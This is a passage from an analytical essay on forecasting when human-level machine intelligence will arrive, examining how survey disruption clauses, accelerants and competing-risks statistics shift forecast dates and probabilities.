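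On balance, the clause is better read as excluding scenarios with a long legal ban but not those with a voluntary slowdown. But its eight words don't settle either question, and a careful respondent could reverse both answers. The people who produced the 2042 date also had much less reason to think about this, because they answered in December 2024, more than a year and a half before OpenAI's first pause of 2026.

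### Feasibility, adoption and choice

The reminder to "Think feasibility, not adoption" means that some human decisions would not delay HLMI. HLMI would arrive no later if every hospital refused to employ robot surgeons, or if the company that built it kept it to itself. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped plans to release the successor to its GPT-6 Astra model after poorer results in safety tests, according to Exame, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. If that model had been HLMI, HLMI would have existed even without a release.

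The wording for the 39 single tasks in the 2023 survey goes further. A task counts as feasible as long as a leading laboratory could build a system to do the task in under a year, so a decision not to build doesn't affect the answer, and neither does a decision not to deploy. If OpenAI had been ten months away from a laundry-folding robot when it paused in September, the task would already have been feasible on the first day of the pause, and it would have stayed feasible even if the company had abandoned the robot.

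It is unclear how respondents should treat a decision not to build HLMI. The question is about when HLMI will exist, but Grace and colleagues head their results "How soon will 'High-Level Machine Intelligence' be feasible?", as if existence and feasibility were the same thing. If a laboratory could build HLMI but declined to, the date of feasibility would not change, but the answer to the literal question would be later unless the respondent treated the refusal as a major negative disruption.

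Neither version of the feasibility wording excludes the effects of a chip shortage. A laboratory without chips can't build the system even if it wants to, so a war over Taiwan would delay feasibility itself, and only the disruption clause could exclude that delay from the forecast. A legal ban is harder to classify. The engineers would still have the skill and the machines, which suggests that they "could" build the system, but they couldn't lawfully choose to. A respondent who regards the ban as society's decision not to build the system might ignore it even if she doesn't consider it a disruption.

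### The case for the clause, and its cost

The clause keeps researchers to the subject they know, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* counts their direct knowledge of technical progress as a strength of expert surveys. The clause also makes their answers easier to compare. Without it, two researchers with identical views about the technology could give dates decades apart because one worries more about war. Readers would then have trouble telling a disagreement about AI from a disagreement about world politics. ESPAI's 2022 questionnaire also took an estimated median of 15 minutes to complete, which leaves little time for a serious forecast of AI or world politics.

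A date that assumes no disruptions is also useful in itself. Portfolio points out that the expected arrival of HLMI determines how long regulators and developers have to solve the safety problems. A government considering a ten-year pause needs to know when HLMI would arrive if nobody intervened. A forecast that assumed a likely pause would give a later date, and might persuade the government that it didn't need to act. For this purpose, researchers should leave bans and agreements out of their forecasts even if they expect them.

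Respondents who understand the clause differently answer different questions. The invented researcher's 100 futures, 20 of them derailed, illustrate this. Suppose civilisation-scale catastrophes derail 5 of those futures, and in the other 15 a war over chips or a long ban stops AI research and little else. HLMI arrives by 2045 in 40 of the 100 futures, and by 2055 in 50.

| Reading | Futures she keeps | Chance of HLMI by 2045 | Median year |
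|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 95 | 42% | About 2052 |
| Broad | 80 | 50% | 2045 |

(The 2052 date assumes that arrivals between 2045 and 2055 are evenly spread.) Her beliefs are the same in both rows. If a survey averages answers from people using both readings, the result falls somewhere between the two figures, and there is no way to tell how many people used each reading.

This undermines the best argument for the clause, which is that researchers can supply the technical forecast while somebody else supplies the risk of disruption. An analyst can't combine the two correctly unless she knows which disruptions the researchers left out. Suppose she estimates a 20% chance of derailment and assumes that everyone used the broad reading. If they did, she multiplies their 50% by 0.8 and gets 40%, the correct unconditional chance for 2045. If they used the narrow reading, she multiplies their 42%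 by 0.8 and gets about 34%, which is too low because the 42% already reflects the risk of the chip wars and bans.

Adding a list of examples to the clause would reduce the confusion but make new results harder to compare with those from earlier rounds. ESPAI routinely gives different versions of a question to random groups of respondents, so it could keep the old wording for one group and give another a version that states whether wars, bans and voluntary pauses count. The difference between the two groups' forecast dates would show how much the missing definition affects the answers.

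## Do these conditions remove accelerants too?

Taken literally, the disruption clause excludes only "major negative disruption", so accelerants stay in the forecast. A respondent who thinks the American government might launch a huge AI crash programme in 2030 should allow for it in her HLMI date, even though she sets aside the possibility of a war that would destroy chip factories. The 2011 survey's wording, "Assuming no global catastrophe halts progress", also excludes only events that hinder progress.

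This normally makes the date earlier than an unconditional forecast, which includes both kinds of surprise. The literal clause takes out the worst setbacks and keeps every windfall. (Ordinary luck in research, such as finding a better algorithm sooner than expected, belongs in the forecast whatever the clause means.)

War can also speed up AI development. A government at war might give its AI researchers unlimited money and chips, much as the United States funded nuclear physicists in the Manhattan Project. A respondent who takes the clause literally excludes that future because of the war, even though it includes a crash AI programme. If she thinks such programmes would speed up AI by more than the fighting slowed it down, excluding those futures makes her date later. The clause therefore gives an earlier date only if the futures it excludes are slower, on balance, than the rest. That seems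 likely, but it depends on what respondents believe about wars.

### The business-as-usual reading

A respondent could also take "human scientific activity continues" to mean that things go on much as they are now. She would then imagine ordinary research with steadily growing budgets, and leave out a wartime AI programme because it would be abnormal. She might also leave out research by AI systems because it isn't human.

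The word "negative" is the main evidence that the condition doesn't remove accelerants, since it would be pointless if the clause excluded good surprises too. Human scientists can also keep working while AI systems do research alongside them. But people answering a fifteen-minute survey don't read sentences that closely, and "continues" suggests that things go on as before. The 2011 wording has no such verb and is harder to misread.

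The clause is probably meant to keep AI researchers to the subject they know, which would exclude some accelerants but not others. Researchers have no special insight into whether a government will start a crash programme, so they should set that possibility aside along with wars. They should still consider whether AI systems will soon do useful AI research, because their expertise is relevant to that question.

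Here are the invented researcher's 100 futures again, 20 of them derailed. Suppose that ten of the 20 futures with HLMI by 2035 owe their early date to an accelerant:

| What she leaves out | Futures she counts | Chance of HLMI by 2045 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 40% | 2055 |
| Derailments | 80 | 50% | 2045 |
| Derailments and accelerants | 70 | 43% | About 2050 |
| Accelerants | 90 | 33% | After 2055 |

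Under the business-as-usual reading, her date moves halfway back to the unconditional one, and it could move all the way. If she keeps the ten accelerated futures but imagines them without the accelerant, and HLMI then comes after 2055 in each of them, HLMI arrives by 2055 in 40 of her 80 futures. Her median year is then 2055, the same as if she had ignored the clause.

No known evidence shows which reading respondents adopt. Some evidence suggests that AI researchers think about one of the accelerants, the automation of AI research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them named it as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. A respondent who expects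 little acceleration would give nearly the same date under either reading. The interviewees aren't typical of the field, though. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the team approached some of them because they had published on the subject.

What counts as usual also changes over time. In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues found that respondents gave a 50% chance that AI could research and write a high-quality machine learning paper within 19 years, and a 50% chance of HLMI within 24 years. On those figures, AI that could do such research would arrive only five years before HLMI and have little time to speed up its development. Different groups of people answered the two questions, though, so the gap may not match what any individual expected. Three years later, AI systems were already helping to build their successors. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the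 scenario *AI 2027*, cites surveys in which Anthropic employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months, though the group thinks the employees probably overestimate the effect. Even so, a respondent who assumed business as usual in 2026 would have to include some research by AI.

### What extra money would do

Of the surveys that have asked about speed-ups in other ways, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) came closest to measuring how an accelerant would change a date. It surveyed 21 people in March 2009 at AGI-09, a conference in Washington on artificial general intelligence. Participants gave best guesses and confidence intervals, with and without massive extra funding, for when AI would reach four milestones: passing a third-grade school test, passing a Turing test by conversing well enough to be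 taken for a human, doing Nobel-quality science, and surpassing humans.

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, a magazine summary by Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), gives the extra sum as $100 billion a year. Without this funding, the median dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI passing the Turing test were 2020, 2040 and 2075. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports that the extra funding changed predictions by only a few years. It also mentions a typo that turned $100 billion into $1 billion for some participants, so the results may understate how much difference participants thought massive funding would make.

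Many participants thought that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people, and that money couldn't buy those breakthroughs. Several expected massive funding to slow the field down because "many scholars would focus on making money and administration". One argued that researchers build each generation of tools with the previous one, and that a crash project would still have to wait for the tools to mature. Several pointed to Japan's Fifth Generation project, a well-funded computing programme that followed a single paradigm and failed. They favoured modest grants for a variety of groups.

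Goertzel and colleagues consider this scepticism sincere, since these experts would have benefited most from the money. That is fair, but sincere experts can still be wrong about what holds their field back. ESPAI's respondents in 2023 thought funding had mattered a good deal. Large sums have also become more normal. One startup founder told Field and colleagues that AI labs have to raise "another $20 billion every year". Some of what AGI-09 participants imagined as an accelerant would now count as business as usual.

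The 2009 result can't be used to correct an HLMI date. Passing a Turing test is a much easier milestone than outperforming human workers at every task, and the 21 participants were probably more optimistic about AGI than the field as a whole. Nobody asked them how likely the extra money was. This matters because an accelerant that would bring HLMI forward by ten years hardly affects the forecast if it has a 1% chance of happening.

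### Halved inputs and an intelligence explosion

ESPAI's question about halving the past decade's inputs, such as funding or researchers' effort, covers a slowdown rather than an accelerant. To use it to estimate an accelerant's effect, an analyst would have to assume that doubling an input has the opposite effect of halving it.

Suppose again that halving funding cuts the pace of progress by 30%. If doubling it raises the pace by the same factor, the same progress takes 70% of the time, and the 24-year wait for HLMI in the 2023 survey falls to about 17 years. But doubling could achieve almost nothing, because laboratories might find no more chips to buy, even though halving their budgets would force them to drop projects. The answers about the past don't show which of these effects of doubling is more likely, or whether the same relationship between funding and progress will hold for the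 next 24 years.

Grace and colleagues report that respondents thought that, of the five inputs, halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms would have made the least difference. This could suggest that adding AI researchers would help less than cheaper computing would, but the question concerned a modest reduction in human effort, and AI systems might add far more labour than humans have ever supplied.

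ESPAI also asks about an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems do nearly all research and development and so speed up further progress in AI. The argument in the questionnaire is that technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent in both 2022 and 2023 gave it an "even chance" of being broadly correct, Grace and colleagues report. Two related questions asked for probabilities at fixed times after HLMI:

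| Development | 2 years after HLMI | 30 years after HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatically faster technological progress worldwide | 20% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% | 60% |

These answers are about a world that already has HLMI, so they can't imply that it will arrive sooner. But the feedback loop could start before HLMI, because AI systems might do nearly all AI research while robots still struggled with plumbing, and HLMI requires machines to do both. A respondent who finds the argument plausible may or may not have allowed for this when she gave her HLMI date a few pages earlier.

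Turning a business-as-usual forecast into a literal one would take a calculation like this:

F(t) = a · A(t) + (1 − a) · B(t)

F(t) is the probability that HLMI arrives by year t if nothing derails research. In those futures, a is the chance of an accelerant, A(t) is the probability of HLMI by year t if the accelerant happens, and B(t) is the probability if it doesn't. In the invented example, a is 10 out of 80, or 12.5%, A(2045) is 100% and B(2045) is 43%, which gives the 50% in the table. An analyst with a published survey date doesn't know a, A(t) or B(t). She also doesn't know whether the date comes from F, which includes the accelerant, or B, which excludes it, so she could count the same accelerant twice if she adjusts for it.

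### A condition that removes every kind of slowdown

The AI Futures Project made its own condition much clearer in August 2026. Its forecasts now assume that development goes "as fast as is technically feasible", for example because no government intervenes to slow it down. This excludes wars, bans and negotiated pauses, so nobody has to decide whether a planned pause is a "negative disruption". The forecasts still include AI systems doing AI research, and the group's model calculates how they would speed up further progress.

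The group says it had not been clear about this before. Its supplementary materials implied that the forecasts were adjusted for non-technical slowdowns, but the forecasters hadn't thought much about it, and some explicitly assumed the opposite. The group chose the new condition because it considers forecasting the feasible pace more informative than trying to weigh various levels of slowdown. Since a few professional forecasters who publish together differed on this, ESPAI's respondents probably differ too.

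The AI Futures Project's main milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August forecasts are slightly earlier than April's, and the group had published no newer timelines update by late November.

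A simple version of the August method starts with how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes engineers twice as fast, that the excess over normal speed doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to 20 times normal speed. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. The calculation gives a date of about May 2028 and includes no term for a new law or a war.

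Kokotajlo also compares real progress with *AI 2027*. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. His colleague Brendan Halstead is more cautious, putting the chance of an Automated Coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. He thought the model's estimates of 70% and nearly 90% were too confident.

An Automated Coder is a much narrower system than HLMI. The group defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A reader commenting on the forum copy of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts Kokotajlo's median for AGI less than two and a half years away, which would mean early 2029 at the latest. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that in an interview recorded in July, Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median for the full automation of AI research and development. They don't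 say in their summary whether that date assumes no slowdown.

All the August dates lean early, because the condition removes the non-technical reasons for delay but keeps the reasons for speed. Kokotajlo's group has proposed one such delay in AI 2040: Plan A, a verified deal between the United States and China under which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of within a few years. Rodriguez and Cox report that the group gives this plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance.

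Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 60% chance by 2035 if nothing slows development. If she also sees a 20% chance of a deal that prevents it until at least 2040, and thinks the deal is equally likely whether progress is fast or slow, her unconditional chance for 2035 is 48%. The possible deal alone moves her median year past 2035, even without accounting for a war or a unilateral ban.

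An "early-side" date is early relative to the same forecaster's unconditional date, so a forecaster who overestimates the technical difficulty can still name a year that turns out to be too late. The August dates also aren't the earliest conceivable ones. Researchers told Field and colleagues that companies must divide limited computing power between their own research and their customers. A crash programme that gave all of it to research might succeed sooner than a forecast extrapolated from today's pace would predict.

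The condition also makes the forecasts harder to check. OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay in 2026 have already made development slightly slower than is technically feasible. If there is no Automated Coder by 2030, critics will have to work out how much of the error is due to such slowdowns before they can blame the forecasters.

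## How does removing derailments change the probabilities?

A derailment affects an AGI forecast only if it happens before AGI arrives. Medical statisticians deal with the same problem when one disease might kill a patient before another can, and their methods apply to AGI forecasts with little change.

Austin, Lee and Fine (2016), in *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data*, define a competing risk as an event that prevents the event under study from happening. Death from cancer, for instance, prevents a patient from dying of heart disease. Likewise, a nuclear war that permanently set back civilisation would prevent it from building AGI.

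Their example is 16,237 people treated for heart failure in Ontario hospitals. Within five years, 5,970 of them had died of cardiovascular causes and 4,245 of other causes, so the five-year risk of cardiovascular death was 36.8%.

The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard tool for this kind of data, gives 43.0% if the analyst treats the other deaths as "censoring". The analyst then handles a patient who dies of cancer as if he had lost touch with the researchers, and assumes that his later risk of cardiovascular death would have matched that of the patients still in the study. The 43.0% applies to a hypothetical population in which nobody dies of anything else. Austin and colleagues doubt its relevance to many practical questions, and *Competing Risks* (2025) calls the method a "common but flawed practice" for estimating real risks.

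Surveys with the disruption clause ask AI researchers for something like the 43.0%, while an unconditional forecast corresponds to the 36.8%. Mistaking the first for the second can overstate a risk. Austin and colleagues cite a study of coronary heart disease in older women in which a standard model classed 18% of them as high-risk, while a model that allowed for deaths from other causes classed only 8% that way.

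### One world, three probabilities

Imagine a new set of 100 equally likely futures and a deadline of 2050. AGI, as defined in the question, comes first in 45 of them. A permanent derailment comes first in 15. In the remaining 40, neither happens by the deadline.

The unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is 45%, because the 15 derailed futures and the 40 in which research takes longer all count as futures without AGI by then.

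Suppose a forecaster learns that no derailment came first. She excludes the 15 futures in which one did, and AGI arrives in 45 of the remaining 85, or 53%. She should also enter this number on a platform that annuls its question after a derailment. Cancer researchers use the same kind of probability. Pepe (1991), in *Inference for Events with Dependent Risks in Multiple End-Point Studies*, gives the example of the chance that a tumour returns, given that the treatment has not killed the patient.

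A different question is how often AGI would have arrived by 2050 if derailments had been impossible. This calculation keeps all 100 futures. The 45 with AGI still have it, and the 40 with neither event are unchanged because they had no derailment to remove. Without the derailment, AGI might have arrived by 2050 in all, some or none of the other 15, so the answer is between 45% and 60%.

Statisticians call these limits Peterson's bounds. Bedford and Meilijson (1995), in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, state them for a machine with two modes of failure. For AGI they become:

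G(t) ≤ F(t) ≤ G(t) + D(t)

G(t) is the probability that AGI arrives by year t, before any derailment. D(t) is the probability that a derailment happens by year t, before AGI arrives. F(t) is the probability that AGI would arrive by year t if derailments were impossible.

Getting a single number for F(t) takes a further assumption, usually that the two risks are independent, meaning that knowing when AGI would arrive doesn't help predict when a derailment would. Suppose also that AGI stays three times as likely as a derailment throughout the period, in line with the 45% and the 15%. AGI then accounts for three-quarters of the combined hazard. The chance that neither event happens is 40%, so the chance that AGI doesn't arrive, with derailments removed, is 0.4^0.75, or about 50%. F(t) is therefore also about 50%.

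The heart patients allow the same comparison. Their second and fourth figures below follow from the numbers of deaths:

| Probability | Invented world: AGI | Heart patients: cardiovascular death |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | 45% | 36.8% |
| Given that the competing event did not come first | 53% | 49.8% |
| Competing event impossible, risks independent | About 50% | 43.0% |
| Competing event impossible, no assumption about independence | 45–60% | 36.8–62.9% |

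In both columns, the conditional probability is higher than the one that assumes independence, because slow progress leaves more time for a derailment. Excluding derailed futures therefore removes a larger share of slow futures than of fast ones, so progress in the remaining futures looks faster than the technology alone would make it.

### Why data cannot settle the third number

The answer would be near 60% if derailments mostly occurred in futures where AGI was about to arrive. Bans might follow this pattern, since governments are more likely to ban AGI when it looks close. The answer would be near 45% if derailments mostly occurred in futures where AGI was still far off, for example because wars tend to break out in poor and divided worlds where research was already slow.

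Bedford and Meilijson illustrate the problem with machine parts. A power cut on the public grid may well be independent of the condition of the part it stops. Preventive maintenance depends on that condition, because a competent engineer replaces a part when she expects it to fail soon. An earthquake that destroyed chip factories would be like the power cut, and a ban in response to alarming AI systems would be like the maintenance. A forecaster who assumes that both events are independent of how advanced AI is would probably be wrong about the ban.

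In *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, Tsiatis (1975) imagined that each animal in an experiment has a "potential survival time" for every cause of death, meaning the age at which that cause would kill it if no other cause existed. An experimenter sees only the earliest of these ages and its cause. Tsiatis proved that any pattern of deaths she observes could come from independent potential survival times. Dependent ones can produce the same pattern but lead to different predictions about what would happen if one cause disappeared. A good fit to the data is therefore no evidence of independence, however much data she collects.

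His example has two causes of death whose potential survival times depend on each other. The probability that the first time exceeds t₁ and the second exceeds t₂ is:

exp(−λt₁ − μt₂ − δt₁t₂)

The first two terms give each cause its own hazard rate, and the δ term links the two causes. If the first cause were the only one, an animal would survive past age t with probability exp(−λt). An analyst who assumed independence would calculate exp(−λt − δt²/2) instead. With λ = 0.1, μ = 0.2 and δ = 0.02, the true chance that the first cause alone would kill an animal by age 10 is 63%, but the analyst would get 86%, even with perfect records of a million animals.

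For some common types of model, *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) establishes conditions under which information about individual cases, such as patients' ages or treatments, makes it possible to work out the probabilities with a competing risk removed. But this requires many cases that differ from one another, and the development of AGI is a single case that is still in progress.

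Assuming that risks are independent can change an important conclusion even when data are plentiful. American deaths from heart disease fell steeply after 1970, while the age-adjusted death rate from cancer in 2000 was about the same as in the early 1970s. Many people therefore declared the "war on cancer" a failure, but some of those saved by better heart treatment had lived long enough to die of cancer. Honore and Lleras-Muney (2004), in *Bounds in Competing Risks Models and the War on Cancer*, dropped the assumption that the two risks were independent and calculated bounds instead. They found that the time until death from cancer had increased by about 10% for white men and 20% for white women, much larger improvements than earlier estimates had shown.

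For AGI, the missing information has to come from judgement. A survey with the disruption clause collects that judgement directly, which is an advantage of the clause. An analyst with only unconditional forecasts would have to make her own guess about how the two risks are related to infer the date without derailments.

### A yearly chance of derailment

To calculate how far derailments move the median year for AGI, a forecaster needs the probability of AGI by each year, not just by a single deadline. The simplest model gives AGI a constant hazard rate a and permanent derailment a constant hazard rate d, and treats the two as independent, so the possibility of derailment doesn't change a.

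The chance that neither event has happened by year x is e^(−(a+d)x). Multiplying this by a and by the length of a short interval gives the chance that AGI arrives first in that interval. Adding up all the intervals from now until year t gives:

P(AGI by t) = a/(a+d) × (1 − e^(−(a+d)t))

The part in brackets is the chance that one of the two events has happened by year t, and the fraction is the share of cases in which that event is AGI. As t grows, the part in brackets approaches 1 and the curve levels off at a/(a+d). *Reflection on modern methods* (2021) gives the general rule that the curve for one cause of failure levels off at the probability that the failure comes from that cause, even when the hazards aren't constant.

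The 2023 ESPAI had a median of 24 years for HLMI under the disruption clause. With a derailment hazard of 1% a year, the calculation goes like this:

1. Without derailments, 1 − e^(−24a) = 0.5, so a = ln 2 / 24 = 0.0289, or about 2.9% a year.
2. With d = 0.01, a + d = 0.0389 and a/(a+d) = 0.743. The chance that HLMI ever arrives is therefore 74%.
3. At the new median, 0.743 × (1 − e^(−0.0389t)) = 0.5, so e^(−0.0389t) = 0.327.
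4. Taking logarithms gives t = 1.118 / 0.0389, or about 29 years.

Other hazard rates work the same way. These are round numbers, chosen to show how the formula behaves:

| Derailment hazard per year | Chance of HLMI within 24 years | Median | Chance that HLMI ever arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 24 years | 100% |
| 0.5% | 47% | 26 years | 85% |
| 1% | 45% | 29 years | 74% |
| 2% | 41% | 38 years | 59% |
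| 3% | 37% | None | 49% |

The 1% row nearly matches the 45/15/40 world. After 24 years, HLMI has come first in 45% of futures, a derailment has come first in 16%, and neither has happened in 39%.

Raising the derailment hazard from 0 to 1% delays the median by five years, and raising it from 1% to 2% delays it by more than nine more. With a 2% hazard, the probability of HLMI never exceeds 59%, and the curve is already flattening as it approaches 50%. Once the derailment hazard reaches the HLMI hazard of 2.9%, the curve never passes 50%, so the forecast has no median year.

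The risk of derailment has little effect on early dates. Without derailments, the forecast reaches 10% after about 3.6 years, and a 1% annual risk of derailment delays this by less than a month. The forecast would reach 90% after about 80 years without derailments, but with that risk it never exceeds 74%.

A constant hazard for HLMI matches the averaged ESPAI curve up to the median, since that curve passed 10% four years after the survey, even though research presumably gets closer to its goal over time. A single respondent's curve is usually steeper than the average of everyone's, and a steeper curve means a smaller shift in the median. Suppose someone is sure that, without derailments, HLMI would arrive between 20 and 28 years from now, with every date in that range equally likely. Her median is also 24 years, but a 1% derailment hazard moves it by only about one year, though it lowers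 her probability that HLMI ever arrives to 79%.

An unconditional forecast can also change when nobody has changed their mind about AI. Austin and colleagues found that cancer had almost no effect on the rate of cardiac death among the heart patients who were still alive. But the incidence of cardiac death was substantially lower in patients with cancer, because more of them died of other causes first. Similarly, a rise in the perceived risk of war would lower the unconditional chance of HLMI by 2050, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the technology had become harder to build.

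The assumption of independence matters here too. Suppose an analyst knows only the unconditional pattern, with hazards of 2.9% for HLMI and 1% for derailment, and wants the median without derailments. Bedford and Meilijson worked out this case for their machine. If HLMI's hazard would still be constant over time without derailments, it could be anywhere from 2.9% to just under 3.9%, which puts the median between about 18 and 24 years. Independence gives the latest date in that range, so assuming it may lead engineers to overestimate a machine's reliability and AI forecasters to overestimate the time until HLMI.

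### Derailments that end

Most plausible derailments are probably temporary, although this section has so far treated them all as permanent. Countries can rebuild chip factories, and a later government can repeal a ban. Statisticians use an illness-death model, which *Reflection on modern methods* contrasts with competing risks, when a patient can either die without falling ill or fall ill first and die later. A temporary derailment corresponds to the illness and AGI to death, since AGI can still arrive after the derailment.

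The simplest way to handle one is as a delay. The invented researcher from earlier had 100 futures, and an early derailment struck 20 of them. Suppose each of these derailments costs ten years and then ends, and that the 20 futures would otherwise have had the same spread of HLMI dates as the other 80. HLMI that was due in 2035 now arrives in 2045:

| Year | No derailments | 20 futures delayed by ten years | 20 futures derailed for good |
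|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| 2045 | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| 2055 | 62.5% | 60% | 50% |
| Median year | 2045 | About 2048 | 2055 |

The delays move her median by only about three years. They don't change the chance that HLMI ever arrives, so they can't leave her without a median year.

The effect of an interruption depends on how much research time is lost, which may be more or less than the length of the interruption. If theorists keep working during a ban on large training runs, the field may catch up quickly once the ban ends. A three-year war could set research back ten years if it destroyed factories and scattered the people who knew how to run them.

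Whether a derailment counts as permanent also depends on the forecast date. A thirty-year interruption that starts in 2030 has the same effect as a permanent one on a forecast for 2050, but is only a delay in a forecast for 2100. An analyst therefore needs to know how long derailments last, and can't apply one hazard rate for them to every date on the curve.

### "Assume it does not happen" and "given that it did not happen"

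As with the AI-caused disasters earlier, a forecaster who hears "assume there is no war" could discard the futures with a war, or keep them and imagine them without the war. Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018), in *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings*, call the probability of an event in a world without the competing event (here, the war) the risk "under elimination". To estimate it, researchers have to imagine an intervention that removes the competing event and assume that no unmeasured factor influences both that event and the one they are studying.

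Rivalry between states is a likely example of such a factor. It could make governments spend heavily on AI, and it could also start a war that destroys AI laboratories. If so, peaceful futures have less of the rivalry that drives AI research, so they aren't a fair sample of all futures.

Suppose 50 of the 100 futures are tense and 50 are calm. War derails 15 of the tense ones early on. In the other 35, governments race, and AGI arrives by the deadline in 28, or 80%. No war breaks out in the calm futures, but research is slower and AGI arrives in only 17 of the 50, or 34%. Altogether, AGI comes first in 45 futures and derailment in 15, as before. The phrase "no war" can now mean several things:

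| How the forecaster treats war | Chance of AGI by the deadline |
|---|---|
| She allows for it | 45% |
| She discards the 15 futures with a war | 53% |
| She keeps all 100, with the same rivalry but no war | 57% |
| She keeps all 100, and the rivalry never develops | 34% |

In the third row, AGI arrives in 40 of the 50 tense futures (80%) and in 17 of the calm ones. Discarding the war futures lowers her probability by four points, which would correspond to about three years near the median of the 24-year curve.

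The last row falls outside Peterson's bounds, which allow nothing below 45%. The bounds hold only if removing derailments changes nothing else, but ending the rivalry also slows research in tense futures where no war would have happened. Young and colleagues raise the same difficulty in medicine. A study that asks about prostate cancer deaths in a world without other causes of death implies some way of preventing those other deaths, but rarely specifies one. A forecaster who removes a war also has to choose what prevents it. Deterrence might prevent the war and leave the race as intense as ever, whereas a settlement between the rivals might end the race too.

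Peace could also speed up AI research, because chips and researchers move more freely between friendly countries. Discarding the war futures would then give a higher chance of AGI than imagining the wars away. No known evidence shows which effect is stronger.

The word "assume" in ESPAI's clause seems to mean that respondents should imagine removing the wars, since they are to suppose that science continues rather than learn that it did. But the clause doesn't specify what else stays the same. Adding, for instance, that states compete over AI as much as the respondent expects them to would rule out the 34% answer and make the 57% answer the natural one.

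## How far do the dates move when derailments are estimated separately?

The delay that derailments add to a median year depends heavily on their hazard rate, which ESPAI doesn't ask respondents to estimate. A few groups of forecasters have estimated parts of that rate, mostly while studying something else.

### Catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. The institute offered rewards for accuracy and for well-argued explanations.

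The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for the superforecasters:

| Cause of the catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% |
| AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Natural or engineered pathogens | – | – | 1.8% |

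The AI experts thought an AI catastrophe was much more likely than the superforecasters did. The median forecast among 30 experts was 0.35% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100. The 2100 figure is higher than the superforecasters' estimate for a catastrophe of any kind by then.

A 9.05% chance over the 78 years to 2100 is equivalent to a hazard rate of about 0.12% a year. The superforecasters' answers for 2030 and 2050 give rates of 0.11% and 0.14%, so a constant rate fits their answers fairly well. A derailment hazard of 0.12% a year moves a 24-year median to about 24.5 years under the hazard formula.

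Even half a year is probably an overestimate of the shift from catastrophes of this size, because the calculation assumes that each one ends AI research for good. But the threshold is so high that the Second World War, which killed roughly 3% of the world's population, wouldn't have counted. The estimate therefore applies only to the narrow reading of the disruption clause.

The total also includes catastrophes caused by AI, and one that happens after AGI arrives can't delay AGI. The superforecasters seem to have had this kind mainly in mind. In a follow-up survey, 78 of them gave a median 1% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. Their tournament forecasts, which had no such condition, had a median of 0.225%. Subtracting the 2.13% for AI from the total leaves about 7%, which moves the 24-year median by only about four months. (This is a rough calculation, because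 the forecasters estimated the total separately and its parts don't add up to it.)

Adding the experts' 12% for AI to the superforecasters' 7% for everything else gives a 19% chance of catastrophe by 2100, or about 0.27% a year. The median then moves by only about a year, even if every AI catastrophe comes before HLMI and permanently derails research.

Nobody can check forecasts for 2100 yet, so the Forecasting Research Institute rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say about the later dates. Hadshar reports that the AI experts who were best at this, only five people, gave a median probability of 3% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for AI experts overall. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025.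 Which group is right makes little difference to the date of HLMI.

Catastrophes explain only part of the superforecasters' doubts about AGI. In a companion post on timelines, Hadshar reports that they gave a 75% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2100. If every catastrophe in their forecasts came before AGI and prevented it, catastrophes would account for about nine of the remaining 25 percentage points. In their written arguments, the teams gave other reasons for delay, including legislation, a deliberate slowdown and wars, though one team added that an arms race could bring AGI sooner. The teams didn't estimate these effects separately.

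### Wars, bans and slumps before 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, did estimate the probability of such events. They define transformative AGI as a system that can do nearly all human work at human cost or less. They split its arrival by 2043 into ten steps and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones succeed. The estimates are their own judgements, not survey results.

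Five of the steps are technical, such as finding the right algorithms and producing far more chips. Multiplied together, their probabilities come to about 1%. The other five are derailments to avoid:

| Derailment | Chance of avoiding it | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 70% | 70% |
| Delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 63% |
| War | 70% | 44% |
| Pandemic | 90% | 40% |
| Severe depression | 95% | 38% |

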